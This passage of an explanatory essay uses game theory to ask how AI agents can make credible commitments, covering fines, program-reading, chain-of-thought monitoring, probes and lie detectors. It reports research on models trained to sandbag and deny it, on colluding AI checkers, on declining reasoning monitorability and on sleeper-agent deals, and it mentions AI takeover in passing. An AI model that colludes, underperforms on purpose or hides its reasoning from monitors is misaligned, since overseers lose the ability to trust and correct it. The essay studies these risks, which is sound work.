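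The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux and colleagues also consider a trusting program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They proved that when this program meets the cautious one, it cooperates and the cautious one defects. With Susan and Roberto's payoffs, the trusting program would get 5 and the cautious one 8.

Proofs of this kind are far from practical for large language models. In the 2025 paper *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, language models instead read an opponent's code and infer what it will do. This makes trivial differences in wording less important, but it doesn't provide the guarantee of a proof.

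Agents may also see only part of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action they like. They prove that equilibria without random choices then have the same outcomes as if neither player could read the other's program. In these equilibria, Susan and Roberto would both slack, while Alice and Bob could still both hunt stag or both hunt hare.

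If a partner sees only how an agent behaves on a set of test cases, the agent can behave differently in every other case. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter this only if the agent can't distinguish them from the real interaction.

Inspection can also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could avoid a war by letting the other side's inspectors confirm that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also discover its weak point, so it may refuse to let them in, and the war goes ahead. In their model, players solve this with devices that disclose information only to partners whose own devices meet the agreed conditions. They noted in 2023 that existing systems couldn't make commitments of this kind.

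Cooperation between AI systems isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about agents that are supposed to check one another's work but might collude instead. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased cooperation, so letting agents read each other could weaken this kind of oversight.

### What a fine can do

With a penalty, Roberto doesn't need to read Susan's plan or her policy. Suppose Susan has promised high effort and will have to pay a fine of *f* if she breaks her promise. Her payoffs are:

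| | Roberto works hard | Roberto slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan keeps her promise** | 7 | 5 |
| **Susan breaks it** | 8 − *f* | 6 − *f* |

Without the fine, breaking the promise gains her 1 whatever Roberto does, so any fine above 1 makes keeping it the better choice. If Roberto faces the same fine, both work hard and get 7, and neither pays the fine. Each would rather stay uncommitted while the other commits, as with the guilt considered earlier, so the agreement should take effect only if both sign.

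Somebody has to judge whether Susan kept her promise, and may get it wrong. Suppose the judge is right with probability *a*, whether she worked or slacked. She then pays (1 − *a*)*f* on average if she keeps her promise and *af* if she breaks it. Keeping it is better if

(2*a* − 1)*f* > 1.

If the judge is right 90% of the time, the fine has to exceed 1.25, and wrongful fines cost an honest player about 0.13 on average. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the fine has to exceed 5, and wrongful fines cost an honest player 2 on average. Each player gains only 1 from cooperating, so neither would sign. The agreement is worthwhile only if the judge is right more than two-thirds of the time. Paying the fine to the other player removes this limit for players who care only about their average payoffs, because the wrongful fines they pay and receive cancel out.

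Some arrangements can block a breach altogether. Laura could give the money to a trustee before Claudia sends the goods, with instructions to release it on delivery. Claudia then needs to trust the trustee, but Laura's plans no longer matter.

The table compares the three kinds of proof when the proofs are reliable and the players care only about their own payoffs.

| What the player can prove | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Exchange game |
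|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hare hunters may also say "stag" | Both slack: 6, 6 | No trade: 2, 2 |
| Present plan | 9, 9 if at most one plan in eight changes | Both slack: 6, 6 | No trade if Laura thinks ahead |
| Policy | 9, 9 | 7, 7 if each policy can depend on the other | 3, 3 |
| Fine for deviating | 9, 9, even without trust if the fine exceeds 7 | 7, 7 if both face a fine above 1 | 3, 3 if the fine exceeds 2 |

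### Whether a model's written reasoning reveals its plans

Reliable proofs of a model's plans don't yet exist. The most accessible evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that such monitoring might not remain possible. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only what a model does and says. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when they knew they were being monitored.

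The warning soon proved justified. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives two reasons to expect further decreases. Models with better initial training can do more without writing down their reasoning, and later training can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

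Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This helped in all three of the test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. However, a partner would need to know that the developer had used such training and that it had worked on the model in question.

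The reasoning a model writes out may not be what produces its action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers need separate evidence for whether a reasoning trace reflects the model's internal computation and whether a monitor can use it to detect a given behaviour. In one of their case studies, on security vulnerabilities, internal measurements showed that the model represented the relevant information. Yet even a monitor with access to the correct answer did no better than one that always gave the most common answer.

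### Reading plans from inside the model

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether two small open models would call a software tool. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished the two decisions with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The early decision matched the one at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time.

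These predictions are impressive, but a mismatch in nearly one in five cases would be too much for Alice. Esakkiraja and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the other decision. When this worked, the written reasoning often justified the new decision, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence of what caused a choice.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked how a model's plans changed as it reasoned. They had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid and interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which move it would make if it had to choose immediately. Over 1,276 decisions, its preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. At the last point they tested, the preferred move matched the actual one every time.

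The timing of a check therefore matters a lot. A report of the model's preferred move early in its reasoning could be accurate but soon out of date, while a report near the end would have been almost as informative as seeing the move. But the grid included no other player whose announcement might have changed the model's choice after it had finished reasoning.

### How reliable lie detectors are

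A partner could test whether the model is lying about its plan instead of reading the plan directly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) evaluated four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. One was a language model that judged the tested model's written reasoning, two were probes, and the fourth used the probabilities the tested model gave to its answers.

Cooney and colleagues first tested models that they had instructed to lie. The three detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest statements, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide some behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at maths, and to deny it when asked. The same three detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models.

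The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. This was partly because Cooney and colleagues had used written reasoning to confirm that the models knew they were lying, which favours a detector that reads it. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

These lies were mostly about the models' own behaviour and knowledge, not their next move in a game, but the figures help show how much confidence the stag hunt requires. Suppose Alice starts out thinking Bob equally likely to plan stag or hare, and he says "stag" either way. If a detector correctly classifies 82% of lies and 82% of honest statements, and it classifies his statement as honest, she can be 82% sure that he means it. She needs to be 87.5% sure to choose stag herself, even if Bob never changes his plan. To reach that level, she would have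 to be about 61% sure of him before the test, or about 79% sure if the detector were right only 65% of the time.

### What can overturn a true statement

Even a perfect check on an AI's plan would not account for other people's power to change it. An agent usually acts for a principal, the person or company that gives it instructions. It may sincerely say that it will hunt stag and then receive an order to hunt hare. If an agent drops 5% of its stated plans on its own and its principal overrides 10% of the rest, the agent carries out only 85.5% of them. That is too few for Alice, although the 95% it would carry out without overrides would be enough.

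Reading the agent's policy might show that it will pay Claudia unless its principal says otherwise. Claudia then has to predict what the principal will do, and the principal has Laura's incentives and gains 2 by ordering the agent to keep the money once the goods arrive. An agent that refused such orders would be a more dependable partner, but its principal would be less able to correct its mistakes. If the principal would instead pay a fine or lose a deposit when the agent cheats, ordering it to cheat becomes unprofitable and the principal stays in control of the agent.

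The same model can also reach different decisions from the same prompt, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Qwen3-30B often did this in Shi and colleagues' tests. If a partner checks the agent's plan in one run and the agent acts in another, the agent may not form the same plan in the second run. The agent can reduce this problem by including its stated plan in the later run, or by submitting its move in the same run that the partner checked.

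Finally, the developer may update or replace the model between the statement and the action. A partner who read the old model's policy then knows little about the new one's. Replacement also makes it unclear who made the promise. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) leaves open whether the individual making the promise would be the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), a particular instance with its prompt, or a larger system of many instances. A contract with the company that runs the model avoids this question because the company remains bound when the model changes.

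### When developers want AI systems to believe them

Forethought wrote its draft for the reverse problem, in which a company makes an honest offer and an AI has to decide whether to believe it. The draft builds on Lukas Finnveden's proposal *Being honest with AIs*, from Redwood Research. Finnveden worries that developers may accidentally create AI systems whose goals differ from their own. A company might want to pay such a system to reveal its goals, show its full abilities in a test or help with safety research.

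If the AI has to help first, it is in Claudia's position and the company is in Laura's. The AI has more reason for doubt than Claudia, because developers control much of what it sees and regularly test models in invented situations. If accepting a fake offer leaves the AI with Claudia's payoff of 0, and the other payoffs match the exchange game's, it should refuse when more than one in three such offers are fake, even if the company keeps every genuine promise.

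Finnveden suggests that companies avoid deceiving AI systems about deals, and that they choose a particular string of text, an "honesty string", and always tell the truth when it is present. Finnveden also suggests compensating systems that are harmed as a result of helping, especially if the company deceived them.

Forethought turns these ideas into a policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. In place of the string it uses a pair of "honesty tags" around the statements that the company vouches for. MAGMA would filter the tags out of users' messages so that outsiders couldn't use them to lie. The policy distinguishes between what MAGMA "commits" to and what it "intends":

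| Clause | Wording | What the AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| No intentional deception between honesty tags | "commits" | A promise of truthfulness |
| No deceptive offers of cooperation to models unaware of the policy | "commits" | A promise of truthfulness |
| No tampering with data to hide breaches of the policy | "commits" | A promise about conduct |
| Saving the weights of deployed models | "will" | A stated step that makes later payment possible |
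| Compensation for harm | "intends" | A statement of intention |

None of these clauses is a binding commitment in the sense used in the three games. The draft sets no penalty for a breach, but it requires quarterly public reports and protects whistleblowers, which would make a breach more likely to become known and so more embarrassing. Forethought hasn't yet specified how firmly MAGMA would hold to each clause or how it could change the policy, though it recommends that any real policy specify both.

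The two proposals differ most on compensation. Finnveden wants companies to commit to making significant efforts to ensure that AI systems don't regret helping them. In Forethought's clause, MAGMA states only that it intends to pay if it can do so without significantly harming its other interests, and that it can't yet make firm commitments. MAGMA could therefore withdraw most easily when it owed the most. Finnveden's version is also limited, because no company could fully compensate a system that passed up a good chance to take control of the world.

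A credible promise of compensation would reduce the need to tell real offers from fake ones, because the AI would benefit either way. But the compensation would come later and depend on the same company keeping its word. It also wouldn't motivate a system that cares only about the near future.

Both proposals allow exceptions. A company may need to test how a model responds to every kind of input, including false offers, and both would permit this if the developers had prompted or trained the model to expect it. Finnveden accepts that a company may therefore have to choose between a model it can test in this way and one it can credibly make deals with.

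An AI has few ways to check what a developer tells it. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic method that a language model could use to verify a message without external tools, and a developer could tamper with those tools. He suggests relying instead on public commitments, which companies find harder to abandon. Public discussion of these commitments would also end up in the training data of later models, which might recognise that so much discussion would be hard to fake.

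Past conduct would be part of that record. Finnveden criticises an experiment on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours, because the researchers offered a model a deal and didn't honour it when the model confessed. He thinks a later experiment by Ryan Greenblatt set a better precedent. Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal whether it objected to its training, and kept the main commitments, although the original prompt contained false claims about how Anthropic trained its models.

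Honesty tags would be most useful for statements about arrangements that already bind the company. MAGMA can truthfully say between tags that it intends to pay and still change its mind once the AI has helped. But if it truthfully says that an independent trustee holds the money and must release it when the work is done, the AI no longer has to predict what MAGMA will want later.
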